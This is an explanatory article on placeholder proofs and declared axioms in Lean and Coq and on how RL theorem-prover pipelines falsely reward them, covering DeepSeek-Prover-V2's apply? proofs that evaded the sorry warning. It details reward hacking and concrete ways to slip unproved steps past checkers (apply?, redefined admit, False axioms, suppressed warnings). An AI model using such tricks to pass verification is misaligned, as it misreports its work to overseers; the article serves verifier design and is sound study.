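# Placeholder proofs and declared axioms in reinforcement-learning theorem provers

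## How Lean and Coq record an unproved step

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or a language model writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of its logic. Two of the best-known proof assistants are Lean, on which mathematicians have built the large library Mathlib, and Coq, now called Rocq. AI developers use both to train theorem provers, which are language models that write formal proofs. They train these models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat output that earned a reward. The model earns a reward when the proof assistant accepts its proof.

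Lean and Coq accept files that contain incomplete proofs. In Lean, `sorry` closes any goal without a proof. In Coq, `Admitted` ends any proof at any point, and both languages let a user declare a statement as an axiom. People who write proofs by hand rely on these features every day, but a training pipeline has to distinguish such proofs from finished ones. Its ability to do so depends on where the proof assistant records that a step is missing.

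### From source text to the environment

Here is a small theorem in Lean 4, the current version of the language:

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and states that, for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. `by` starts a list of tactics, which are commands that each carry out a step of the proof. `intro h` assumes "p and q" under the name h, which leaves "q and p" as the goal, the statement still to be proved. `exact` proves the goal with a pair made of the right half of h followed by the left half.

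In the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean's developers divide the processing of such a file into stages. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator expands abbreviations in the tree and translates the result into Lean's core type theory, a far more austere language with no tactics and no notation. An overview by the Lean community explains elaboration as working out what the user left implicit, such as the types of variables or the meaning of a plus sign that has several. Running the tactics is part of elaboration as well. For the theorem above, the elaborator produces a term close to this one:

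```lean
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The term is a function that takes two propositions, p and q, and a proof h of "p and q", and returns a proof of "q and p". Lean treats every proposition as a type and every proof of it as an element of that type, so it checks a proof by checking that the term has the type given in the theorem statement.

The kernel does this checking. It is a small program (the official one is in C++, and there are independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself) that does not run tactics or search for proofs. It only checks that the type of the finished term matches the statement. The elaborator must submit every new declaration to the kernel, which is why the notes for Brown CS1715, a university course on Lean, describe the kernel as the last defence against unsound proofs. A faulty tactic can waste time or produce a term that the kernel rejects, but it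 cannot by itself make a false theorem pass, as the introduction to the Lean Language Reference also explains.

When the kernel accepts a declaration, Lean adds it to the environment, the list of definitions, theorems and axioms accepted so far. Later proofs can then cite `swap_and` by name without Lean rechecking its proof. At the end of the file, Lean stores the new entries in a compiled `.olean` file for other files to import.

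The elaborator also keeps a message log of errors, warnings and other notices. This log is separate from the environment, which holds what the kernel accepted, so a program that reads only the log relies on the elaborator to have reported everything. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, makes a similar distinction. Someone who exports a finished proof and checks it separately needs to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, while someone who does not export it also needs to trust the parser and the elaborator.

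### What sorry leaves behind

Suppose the author of the theorem gets stuck after the first tactic:

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  sorry
```

Lean still processes the file to the end. The elaborator needs a term of type "q and p" to put in the last place, and `sorry` supplies one from a constant named `sorryAx`. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives its type:

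```lean
sorryAx {α : Sort u} (synthetic := true) : α
```

For any type α, `sorryAx` yields an element of α. `Sort u` covers both propositions and types of data. A proposition is a type whose elements are its proofs, so `sorryAx` yields a proof of every proposition, including false ones. The argument `synthetic` has no logical content; it marks whether the elaborator inserted the placeholder itself while recovering from an error. If we omit the arguments to `sorryAx`, the whole proof is now the term `fun p q h => sorryAx`.

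The kernel checks whether this function takes a proof of "p and q" to a proof of "q and p". It does, because `sorryAx` has whatever type its position requires. So the kernel accepts the term, and `swap_and` enters the environment as a theorem with the same standing as a proved one.

The kernel is correct to accept a term that uses `sorryAx`, because `sorryAx` is an axiom, meaning a constant with a type and no body, and the type theory allows a term to mention any axiom in the environment. The developers claim that the type theory has no closed, axiom-free term of type `False`, but this claim does not cover terms that use axioms. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates Lean certificates about patent claims. A generator that answered every obligation with `sorry` would pass the kernel's check, so the pipeline accepts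 a certificate only after a second check of the axioms it depends on.

When a proof contains the placeholder, Lean logs the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'". An error would make the build fail, which even a crude script would detect. After a warning, the build still finishes and reports success, so an automated pipeline has to check the log for the message.

Being able to leave steps unproved is useful to people writing long formal proofs. An author typically reduces the main theorem to a handful of lemmas, puts `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, and has Lean check that the lemmas imply the theorem before spending a week proving them. If Lean rejected files with unproved steps, the author could not test this plan until every part was finished, and a team could not divide up the parts. Problem collections for theorem provers also give `sorry` as the proof of each theorem, and the prover's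 task is to replace it.

A Lean proof term can contain the placeholder even when the word `sorry` does not appear in the proof's source. `admit` has the same effect as `sorry`; Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, describes it as an earlier synonym. Some tactics also insert the placeholder. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might fit the goal, and if it finds candidates but no complete proof, it suggests them and closes the goal as `sorry` would. Because Lean's syntax is extensible, an imported file can define a tactic that expands to `sorry` and give it any name. When an ordinary tactic fails, the elaborator reports an error but can fill the gap with `sorryAx` and continue, so that one early mistake does not cause a string of further errors.

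The sorry warning is also narrower than it may appear. It concerns the declaration whose own term contains `sorryAx`, and not the theorems that rest on that declaration:

```lean
theorem helper (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q := by
  sorry

theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨helper p q h, h.left⟩
```

Lean issues the warning for `helper` but not for `swap_and`, whose proof is complete except that it relies on an unproved lemma. Lean's editor likewise shows blue check marks beside a proved theorem even when the theorem depends on something unfinished, as *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference points out. A person working in the editor will usually remember the unfinished lemma, but a script that checks only for a warning on the final theorem will miss it.

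### The standard axioms and the axiom list

Lean has several axioms besides `sorryAx`, most of them harmless. A user declares a new axiom with the keyword `axiom`, a name and a statement. Lean checks only that the statement is well formed, because no program can decide in general whether a new axiom is consistent with the existing ones. Lean therefore accepts a false axiom, which can then be used to prove any statement, just as `sorryAx` can.

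Three axioms come with Lean and carry ordinary mathematics:

- `propext`, with the type `(a ↔ b) → a = b`, asserts that two propositions which imply each other are equal, so that one may replace the other anywhere.
- `Classical.choice`, with the type `Nonempty α → α`, asserts that from the bare fact that a type has some element one can obtain a particular element. It is Lean's version of the axiom of choice.
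- `Quot.sound`, with the type `r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b`, asserts that if a relation r holds between a and b, then a and b become equal once one groups related elements together, as 1 and 13 become the same hour on a clock.

Mathematicians accept Lean's three standard axioms because they already reason this way on paper. In Lean, the three together imply the law of excluded middle (every proposition is either true or false) and most of the standard theorems of analysis. Logicians know that the axioms are consistent with Lean's type theory. According to Coretto, Mathlib uses no others. A proof that relies only on these three is a proof in the sense that nearly every mathematician means.

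The Lean developers list seven standard axioms, but from here on the term means only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. One of the other four is `sorryAx`. The remaining three, `Lean.trustCompiler`, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.ofReduceNat`, mark proofs that relied partly on running compiled code, which is faster than calculating in the kernel but requires trusting the whole compiler. Since Lean 4.29, tactics that run compiled code add a separate axiom for each calculation instead.

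The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem. For the complete version of `swap_and`, the first one above, it prints:

```
'swap_and' does not depend on any axioms
```

For the version that ends in `sorry`:

```
'swap_and' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

And for a finished proof of the law of excluded middle:

```
'excluded_middle' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
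```

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms that a proof depends on, directly or through other lemmas. The list for `swap_and` therefore includes `sorryAx`, because `swap_and` uses the unproved `helper`, even though Lean gives no warning for `swap_and` itself. The result is the same whether the placeholder came from `sorry`, `admit` or a tactic, because the command examines terms in the environment rather than the source text.

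According to the developers, a proof is complete if the output lists nothing beyond the three standard axioms. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished. Any other name is a declared axiom or one of the compiler axioms, and the theorem holds only if that axiom does. The list gives names but not locations, so `sorryAx` appears once however many holes the development has. The list's reliability also depends on the program that computes it.

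A declared axiom can be a legitimate placeholder. Coretto describes StatLean, a Lean statistics library that declares forty-four axioms, most of them standard results that its contributors had not yet proved in Lean. For his own formalization of five classical theorems, he used a version of Mathlib that had no central limit theorem, so he made it a hypothesis of the theorem that needed it. Both approaches leave the assumed result unproved, but a hypothesis appears in the theorem's statement, where any reader can see that the theorem assumes the central limit theorem applies. An axiom does not appear in the statements that depend on it, so readers have to request a list of axioms or read the rest of the file to find it.

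### Admitted, admit and Print Assumptions in Coq

Coq has the same division of labour, with tactics that build a term and a kernel that checks it, but it records an unproved step in a different place. The same theorem, half finished, looks like this:

```coq
Theorem swap_and : forall p q : Prop, p /\ q -> q /\ p.
Proof.
  intros p q h. split.
  - exact (proj2 h).
  - admit.
Admitted.
```

`split` divides "q and p" into two goals. The author proves the first and gives up on the second with `admit`, also called `give_up`. According to the Coq manual's chapter on proof mode, this tactic removes the goal from view so that work on the rest can continue, but the goal is not solved and cannot be solved later in the proof.

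A finished Coq proof ends with `Qed`, which passes the proof term to the kernel. If the kernel accepts the term, Coq stores the theorem in the environment. A proof that uses `admit` has no finished term to pass, so `Qed` fails with an error, and the author can close the proof only with `Admitted`. That command discards the whole proof, including the steps the author completed, and declares the entire original statement an axiom.

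Coq records an unfinished lemma as an axiom under the lemma's own name. Lean keeps the partial proof and puts the shared constant `sorryAx` where the hole is, so the lemma becomes a theorem that depends on `sorryAx`. An auditor can therefore see from Coq's list of axioms exactly which statement is unproved, while Lean's list shows only that some step is missing. However, Coq's list doesn't distinguish unfinished lemmas from axioms the author meant to assume. Lean's does, because intended axioms appear under names other than `sorryAx`.

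At first sight Coq is the stricter of the two, since a pipeline could insist that every proof end in `Qed` and so shut out the `admit` tactic. That would work only against the built-in version. Debian's *admit.v*, a file in its package of the Rocq standard library, has two lines:

```coq
Axiom proof_admitted : False.
Ltac admit := case proof_admitted.
```

The first line declares an axiom that serves as a proof of False. The second redefines `admit` as a case analysis on that proof, which closes any goal because False has no cases. The kernel treats the resulting term as complete, so `Qed` accepts a proof that uses this `admit`. The same proof text would fail at `Qed` with the built-in tactic, and the axiom that makes the difference may be in another file.

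A user can find such axioms by running `Print Assumptions` with the name of a theorem. According to the Rocq manual's chapter on commands, this displays all the axioms, parameters and variables on which the theorem depends. (`Parameter` is another keyword for introducing something without giving a body.) It also lists some dependencies that are not axioms, including definitions made with one of Coq's safety checks switched off, such as the check that recursive functions terminate. If a theorem has no such dependencies, the command prints "Closed under the global context". For a theorem that uses the half-finished `swap_and`, the list includes `swap_and`, and for one that uses the two-line trick, it includes `proof_admitted`.

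Coq also comes with a separate checker, `rocqchk`, which rechecks compiled libraries and everything they depend on. Because it is a standalone program, a malicious tactic that ran during compilation cannot interfere with it. Its exit code is normal on success and positive when it finds an error. It does not treat axioms as errors, so a library full of admitted lemmas passes. According to the Rocq manual, the `-o` option makes `rocqchk` print the names of all assumptions at the end. To detect admitted lemmas, a pipeline has to use this option and read the list.

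The same part of the manual describes `-vos`, a compilation mode that saves time by processing the statements in a file and skipping most of the proofs. The developers warn that it is for use during development only. A pipeline that accepted any file that compiled in this mode would leave most proofs unchecked, so an invalid proof could pass without a placeholder.

### Acceptance as the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a prover in a loop. The pipeline gives the model a formal statement, the model writes multiple candidate proofs, and the pipeline runs each one through the proof assistant and assigns a reward. In the simplest arrangement, the reward is 1 if the proof assistant accepts the candidate and 0 if it does not. The pipeline then updates the model's parameters to make the rewarded candidates more likely and moves on to the next statement. No person reads the proofs, and there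 would be far too many to read.

Whoever writes the pipeline has to decide what "accepts" means. It could mean that the build finished, that the log contains no errors, that the log contains no errors or warnings, or that the list of axioms contains nothing unexpected. The half-finished `swap_and` passes the first two tests and fails the last two. The version built on a separate `helper` also passes the third if the pipeline checks only messages about the final theorem.

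A false accept is a proof that the pipeline counts as correct although nobody has proved the theorem. The theorem's formal statement may be fine. A bad formal statement is a different fault, in which the proof is complete but the theorem does not express what its author meant. Coretto gives a recent example of a badCase statement dispute: OpenAI released a Lean formalization with its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, and critics argued that the Lean theorem establishes less than the accompanying paper claims. The kernel had checked the proof, and the dispute was about the statement.

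A false accept in a finished library can be fixed, but in training the damage compounds. Suppose a model proves a hard theorem honestly in one attempt out of fifty, so that an honest attempt earns 0.02 on average. If the pipeline overlooks `sorry`, an attempt consisting of that one word earns 1 on this theorem and every other, and takes almost no computation. The model can learn to exploit this without any intention to deceive. It will occasionally write `sorry` if its training data include ordinary Lean files in which people leave holes, and the training updates will then make it do so more often. Lean's developers seem to have had a similar concern when they sorted proofs by how much suspicion they deserve. They distinguish honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to fool the checker, and they put AI-generated proofs that no person has reviewed in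 the malicious group.

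## Text filters and compiler warnings as the reward, up to spring 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released one of the first openly available provers of this kind in August 2024. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave each generated proof a reward of 1 if Lean verified it as correct and 0 otherwise. The paper calls this signal accurate and contrasts it with the usual practice for language models, in which a second trained model scores the output. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field the next year, and DeepSeek's was the only prover it found with a released reinforcement-learning version.

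The developers' script has to compute the reward of 1 or 0 from the compiler's exit code, the text of the proof, the messages in Lean's log or the list of axioms, because Lean does not output a reward itself.

### The exit code

When a program ends, it returns 0 to the program that started it if it succeeded and another number if it failed. Lean returns 0 unless it has logged an error. A script that checks only this number rejects proofs with syntax errors, failed tactics or goals left open, but it accepts the half-finished `swap_and`, which causes only a warning. The same check in Coq accepts a file in which every proof ends in `Admitted`.

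Even carefully collected data can contain placeholder proofs. To build a benchmark, *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) took the entries labelled as complete proofs from NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of mathematics problems with Lean proofs, and tested them in Lean. Three failed to compile, and another 26 contained `sorry`. A filter on the exit code would have removed only the three that failed to compile.

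Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Kuaishou describe a reward close to this one for Leanabell-Prover. A proof earned a positive reward if Lean validated all of it and a penalty if Lean found a serious error, such as a type mismatch or an unsolved goal. They ignored warnings as long as compilation succeeded, because many warnings concern harmless redundant steps. Most warnings are harmless, but Lean gives the `sorry` warning the same severity. Their description of the reward does not mention a separate test for `sorry`, and without one a proof consisting of `sorry` would have earned the full reward.

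### Token scans

The easiest way to exclude placeholders is to search the proof's text for `sorry` and reject any proof that contains it. This takes almost no time and does not require Lean. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, call this token scan standard. The scan can also reject other words, such as `admit` and `axiom`.

The scan fails when something other than a listed word inserts the placeholder:

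```lean
theorem anything : False := by
  apply?
```

This "proves" a false statement without containing `sorry` or `admit`, because the tactic `apply?` inserts the placeholder itself. Developers can add `apply?` to the list, but they also need to know every other tactic that does the same. Auguste Poiroux, a developer of LeanInteract, a Python tool for running Lean, ran into this in May 2025 and asked other Lean users which other tactics his tool should look for. No list of names would cover a tactic that an imported file defines under a new name.

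Token scans also reject good proofs:

```lean
theorem has_root : ∃ x : ℤ, x ^ 2 = 4 := by
  -- The equation admits two solutions; the positive one will do.
  exact ⟨2, by norm_num⟩
```

The proof is complete, but a search for the letters `admit` finds them in the comment. Searching for whole words fixes this case but still rejects a comment such as "no sorry needed here". This risk applied to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which Xin and colleagues trained to write its reasoning as comments inside the proof. A search for `axiom` also rejects any proof that cites `Classical.axiomOfChoice`, an ordinary theorem in Lean's library. Developers can strip out comments first and match only whole words. Wrongly rejecting a proof also does less damage than wrongly accepting one. The model loses the reward for one good proof and, if this happens often, becomes less likely to use the word.

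In Coq, a scan for `Admitted` works somewhat better than a scan for `sorry` does in Lean. `Qed` rejects a proof that uses the built-in `admit`, so the word `Admitted` has to appear in the text. But a file can import a redefined tactic like the one in Debian's *admit.v*, which lets its proofs end in `Qed`. If the tactic has an unfamiliar name, the scan misses them.

### The compiler's messages

A script that reads Lean's messages does not need to know how the placeholder got into the proof. The sorry warning depends on the finished term, so it covers `sorry`, `admit`, `apply?` and custom tactics alike, and comments have no effect on it. Each message has a severity (error, warning or information) and a text. In Python, a minimal check looks like this:

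```python
errors = [m for m in messages if m["severity"] == "error"]
holes = [m for m in messages if "declaration uses 'sorry'" in m["data"]]
reward = 1 if not errors and not holes else 0
```

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used a check of this type. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) opened on the Lean community's chat forum, Jason Rute, a researcher who works on machine learning for theorem proving, asked what environment the V1.5 team had used. He also asked whether they had rechecked their proofs with `lean4checker`, a separate program that sends compiled proofs through the kernel again. Huajian Xin, the V1.5 paper's first author, replied on 2 May 2025 that the method was very straightforward and relied on warning messages, and pointed to `verifier.py` in the project's public code. He did not mention a second check.

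V1.5 also used Lean's messages to guide its search for proofs. The model first writes a whole proof, and Lean checks it. If Lean reports an error, the pipeline keeps only the text before the first error, adds Lean's description of the remaining goal as a comment, and has the model continue from there. If Lean reports no error, the pipeline stops searching and counts the theorem as proved. A missing error message would therefore earn an undeserved reward and end the search early.

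A message check can wrongly accept a proof in three ways. The first occurs when the proof depends on an unfinished lemma in an imported file. Lean issues the sorry warning when it compiles the imported file and does not repeat it when it checks the proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, a build without errors or warnings gives the same guarantee as the blue check marks in the editor, which do not cover unfinished dependencies.

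Checks that rely on compiler messages also miss declared axioms, because Lean accepts `axiom` without a warning. Detecting them requires an additional token scan or axiom list. An axiom may also already be in the file before the prover starts. Rute and his colleagues encountered an inconsistent axiom of this kind while working on Graph2Tac, a prover for Coq.

The last gap is that the check works only if Lean's elaborator prints the warning in the expected words. If a new release of Lean worded it differently, the Python code above would find no holes in any proof and would not report a fault. A bug that suppresses the warning has the same effect. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 later produced a false proof for which the usual warning did not print, as Rute (2025) reported. Eric Wieser, another participant in the thread, considered the absence of the warning an untrustworthy test in general. He called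 the missing message a bug in the user interface, which is a fair description because the warning is meant to remind users of unfinished work.

Xin said he had not observed `apply?` in any proof generated by V1.5, which is some evidence that the model had not found that gap. But he was answering a question on a forum, not reporting an audit of the proofs.

### Checks on the proof term

Most pipelines of this period used Lean through the Lean REPL, a program that keeps Lean running and exchanges text with other software. In command mode, the pipeline sends a whole file and receives the messages. In tactic mode, it sends one tactic at a time, and the REPL can examine the resulting proof. Poiroux believed that DeepSeek had used only command mode for V1.5. When he tried tactic mode on a false proof of `1 = 0` that hid `apply?` in an inner definition, the REPL reported the proof as incomplete.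 But he noted that developers had recently fixed bugs in tactic mode that closely resembled accepting a false `apply?` proof.

Pantograph, another interface between Lean and Python, was stricter. Its developer Leni Aniva explained in Jiang's thread that it immediately rejects any tactic that generates a `sorry` during proof search, and checks the whole proof again at the end. This protection applies only if the model works through the tactic interface. Aniva warned that a model that can submit whole files can cheat by adding axioms. Provers such as V1.5 write the entire proof at once, so adopting the stricter interface would have required splitting each proof into separate steps.

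Speed was one reason to rely on compiler messages rather than `lean4checker`. Xin and colleagues trained on about 4,500 theorems, each with two prompts, and sampled 32 proofs per prompt, so one pass takes about 290,000 verifications. Loading Mathlib is slow, so a pipeline saves time by keeping Lean processes running with the library in memory. One forum participant pointed out that running `lean4checker` on every proof would have required more setup and possibly slowed checking.

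### The Kimina Lean Server

Project Numina and Moonshot AI built the Kimina Lean Server for this workload. Dos Santos (2025) announced its release on 24 April 2025 in a forum post titled *Kimina Lean Server*, and said the team had used it to train its own model, Kimina-Prover. The server runs many copies of the REPL in parallel. It splits each file into a header of imports and a body containing everything else, then sends the body to a copy that has already loaded the same imports. In the developers' benchmark with 64 processor cores, this reuse cut the average time per proof from 0.099 to 0.051 seconds.

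For each file the server returns Lean's errors and warnings. Its tools also summarize the result in three fields. On 1 May 2025 Marco Dos Santos posted the summary for a false proof that DeepSeek had printed in its paper on V2:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `has_error` | False |
| `is_valid_with_sorry` | True |
| `is_valid_no_sorry` | False |

So the file compiled, but only as an unfinished proof. It would have earned a reward from a pipeline that checked only for errors, but not from one that required `is_valid_no_sorry`.

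Allowing `sorry` lets a prover check a plan made of unproved lemmas, as human authors do, but only `is_valid_no_sorry` is suitable as a reward for a finished proof. Vamshi and Yang later used the server to guide a search. For each step in a plan, they generated several proofs and used the fraction that compiled without `sorry` as the reward.

The server's correct verdict on the false proof is weaker evidence than it looks, because the server may have run a newer version of Lean than DeepSeek, which used 4.9. Dos Santos did not give the server's version, but its developers ran their benchmark on Lean 4.15. A participant who tested the false proofs reported that the warning went missing only in versions up to 4.12. If the server ran a later version, Lean may have issued the warning that DeepSeek's pipeline never received. The server's design makes it easy to act on a sorry warning, but nothing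 in its developers' description suggests that it could make up for a missing one.

### AlphaProof and the axiom list

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, is the prover that Lean users most often associate with a stronger check. In May 2025, a participant in Jiang's thread who had just run `#print axioms` on DeepSeek's published solutions said that AlphaProof used the same method of verification. Another participant named AlphaProof among projects whose claims of correctness usually rest on that command. Both remarks are second-hand and concern the verification of finished proofs, so they don't show whether DeepMind also listed axioms each time it computed a reward in training.

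The axiom list would have closed two of the gaps in a message check, because it covers dependencies and includes declared axioms. It is also easy to add to a REPL pipeline, since the script only has to append `#print axioms` and the theorem's name to the file and read one more message. The script should require that Lean prints a list, because the command may produce an error if the theorem never entered the environment. Patrick Massot, a mathematician who contributes to Mathlib, cautioned that Lean's developers offer the command as a convenience and that the kernel is the part to rely on.

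### What one false accept is worth

The effect of a rare false accept depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. Xin and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as did Zhang and colleagues. Dos Santos and colleagues do not name the algorithm behind Kimina-Prover in their paper on the server. DeepMind based AlphaProof on AlphaZero, its earlier game-playing system.

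GRPO samples a group of proofs for the same theorem and compares them with one another. Each proof receives an advantage:

```text
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training makes the text of a proof more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. Suppose the model attempts a theorem eight times, and seven are genuine attempts that fail while one contains a placeholder that the check overlooks. The placeholder proof gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The placeholder proof's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failed attempt's advantage is −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38.

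If the check had caught the placeholder, all eight rewards would be 0, equal to their mean, and the group would produce no update from its rewards. When the model cannot prove a theorem, it can therefore learn only from the false accept, which makes the genuine attempts slightly less likely, including any that were close to a proof.

The effect weakens as honest proofs become more common:

| Honest proofs accepted | False accepts | Attempts rejected | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
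|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Both published systems used groups of 32, in which a lone false accept gets an advantage of about +5.57 and each failure about −0.18. Both also limit how quickly such an advantage can change the model. Zhang and colleagues capped the gain from raising the probability of any one token in an update, and Xin and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A cap slows the change but does not reverse it, and the next false accept pushes the model in the same direction.

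Making the reward for a placeholder small does not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the overlooked proof received 0.1 instead of 1 and the other seven still received 0, its advantage would again be +2.65. The same problem affects reward functions that give partial credit. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and fine-tunes models, describes one in its documentation page *DeepSeek-Prover-V2 Reward Functions*. The function is the company's own, not the reward DeepSeek used. It awards 0.1 to 0.4 to a proof containing "sorry" or "admitted", depending on how many tactics the proof uses, and at least 0.5 to a complete proof. On a theorem where no attempt is complete, GRPO with such a function would train the model to write more tactics before using a placeholder, whether or not they brought the proof closer to completion.

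Both teams reduced the danger by their choice of theorems. Xin and colleagues kept theorems that the model already proved at a moderate rate, and Zhang and colleagues kept those with between 2 and 16 accepted proofs in 32 attempts. Most groups of attempts then contain genuine proofs that share the credit. But if a model proves a theorem once in 16 attempts on average, about 13 percent of groups of 32 contain no genuine proof.

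The selection of theorems for training also depends on the verifier. If the verifier wrongly accepts two of 32 attempts at a theorem and rejects the rest, the theorem falls within Zhang and colleagues' range and would enter the training set as a problem of suitable difficulty. False accepts can also affect the data used before reinforcement learning begins. Xin and colleagues used expert iteration, in which earlier versions of the model generated proofs and the model was trained on those that passed verification. Any false accept among them would have been treated as a correct proof in training.

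## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing sorry warning, April and May 2025

DeepSeek released its next prover on 30 April 2025. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 671 billion parameters and a smaller one with 7 billion. The paper reports that the larger model solved 49 of the 658 Lean statements in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from the Putnam Competition, which is a difficult annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The best earlier prover in its comparison had solved 8.

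As with V1.5, DeepSeek trained both models with GRPO on groups of 32 attempts, giving each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. It also kept V1.5's testing environment, Lean 4.9.0 with a verifier that used warnings to detect unfinished proofs. An unfinished proof would therefore earn the full reward if Lean printed neither an error nor the sorry warning. Within two days of the release, readers had found three such proofs.

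### Two proofs in the appendix

Ren and colleagues printed two of the three proofs, those of `putnam_2005_a4` and `putnam_2007_b4`, in their paper and presented them as a success. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they reported that the 7B model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had not, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62. The small model did this in the mode where it writes Lean code directly, without reasoning in words first. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two items from Mathlib's theory of cardinal numbers that did not appear in the large model's proofs. Ren and colleagues took this for a technique that helped with problems about the sizes of finite sets.

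With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 7B model solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote code directly but only 11 when it reasoned first. This was unusual, because reasoning first raised the overall score of both models on the paper's other benchmarks. If all 13 extra problems were false accepts, the model would have 10 genuine solutions without reasoning, close to its 11 with reasoning. This is only suggestive, because the paper includes just two of the proofs.

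On 1 May Wang Jingting, a participant in Jiang's thread, pointed out that both printed proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Jason Rute agreed that something looked wrong, because the proof he looked at did not use most of the theorem's assumptions. Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and found them incomplete. The trade publication InfoQ (2025) soon quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, who relayed the suspicion that the PutnamBench proofs contained an implicit `sorry` which DeepSeek's REPL had not reported.

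The third false proof was in a file of solutions that DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly school-level competition problems, half for testing and half for validation. Auguste Poiroux checked all the released solutions in Lean 4.9.0 and at first reported no problems. Monticone then noticed `apply?` in a validation proof, `algebra_amgm_prod1toneq1_sum1tongeqn`. Poiroux had missed it because Lean 4.9.0 did not give his tool the sorry warning, which had also been missing in the original check.

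The theorem states that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. The model's proof relied on a lemma that the arithmetic mean of any m non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, and it closed this lemma with `apply?`. The lemma cannot be proved as the model wrote it, because it is false for m = 0. In that case the arithmetic mean is 0, since Lean defines division by zero as 0, and the geometric mean is 1.

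### How Lean 4.9.0 lost both messages

The presence of `apply?` does not explain the silence. When Monticone gave Lean 4.9.0 a one-line proof of `False` by `apply?`, it printed the sorry warning as it should. Participants first suspected the REPL, or a limit on the number of messages that the editor displays, because `apply?` can print hundreds of suggestions. The cause turned out to be in Lean itself. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the three DeepSeek proofs to a few lines on 2 May. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, shortened the example so that it no longer needed Mathlib:

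```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0 processes this "proof" of `False` without an error or a warning. Its second line distinguishes it from Monticone's test. Lean arranges types in levels called universes to avoid the paradoxes that arise if a type can contain itself. `Type 0` contains ordinary types, such as the type of natural numbers, `Type 1` contains `Type 0`, and so on. A theorem may leave a level as a variable, but the variable must appear in the theorem's statement unless the author has named it explicitly. `have := Type _` introduces a type at an unspecified level. The proof doesn't use this type, and the statement `False` contains no level.

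Zhu traced what happens next through Lean's source code:

1. `apply?` finds lemmas that might lead to `False` but no complete proof. It closes the goal with an internal function, `admitGoal`, which inserts `sorryAx` with its `synthetic` argument set to true. A synthetic placeholder is supposed to mark a place where the elaborator has already logged an error. `apply?` logs none.
2. The elaborator now has a term with no open goals. Nothing determines the universe level in the second line, so it becomes a variable, `u_1`.
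3. A function named `checkForHiddenUnivLevels` finds that `u_1` does not occur in the statement and raises an error. The error message includes part of the proof term, and the synthetic placeholder is in that part.
4. Lean does not print an error message that contains a synthetic placeholder. It treats the message as a consequence of an earlier error that the user has already seen. Here there was no earlier error, so the user sees nothing.
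5. The error still stops elaboration. The next step would have sent the term to the kernel, added `f` to the environment and issued the sorry warning, but Lean never reaches it.

The rule in step 4 is safe as long as every tactic that inserts a synthetic placeholder reports the failure first. Zhu tested the explanation by replacing `apply?` with an explicit `sorryAx`. Lean reported nothing when `synthetic` was set to true, but reported the universe error when it was set to false.

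Unlike a theorem closed with an ordinary `sorry`, `f` never enters the environment. Morrison showed this by adding a line that used `f` to prove `False` again, which produced an unknown identifier error for `f`.

### The role of Cardinal.toNat

The PutnamBench proofs contain no line like `have := Type _`. Their open universe level comes from `Cardinal.toNat`. A cardinal number measures the size of a set, and in Mathlib every cardinal belongs to a universe level, that of the types whose size it measures. `Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal to a natural number. Rute posted a short example with this structure, simplified here, which "proves" that any two natural numbers are equal:

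```lean
theorem all_equal (n m : ℕ) : n = m := by
  calc
    n = Cardinal.toNat n := by simp
    _ = Cardinal.toNat m := by apply?
    _ = m := by simp
```

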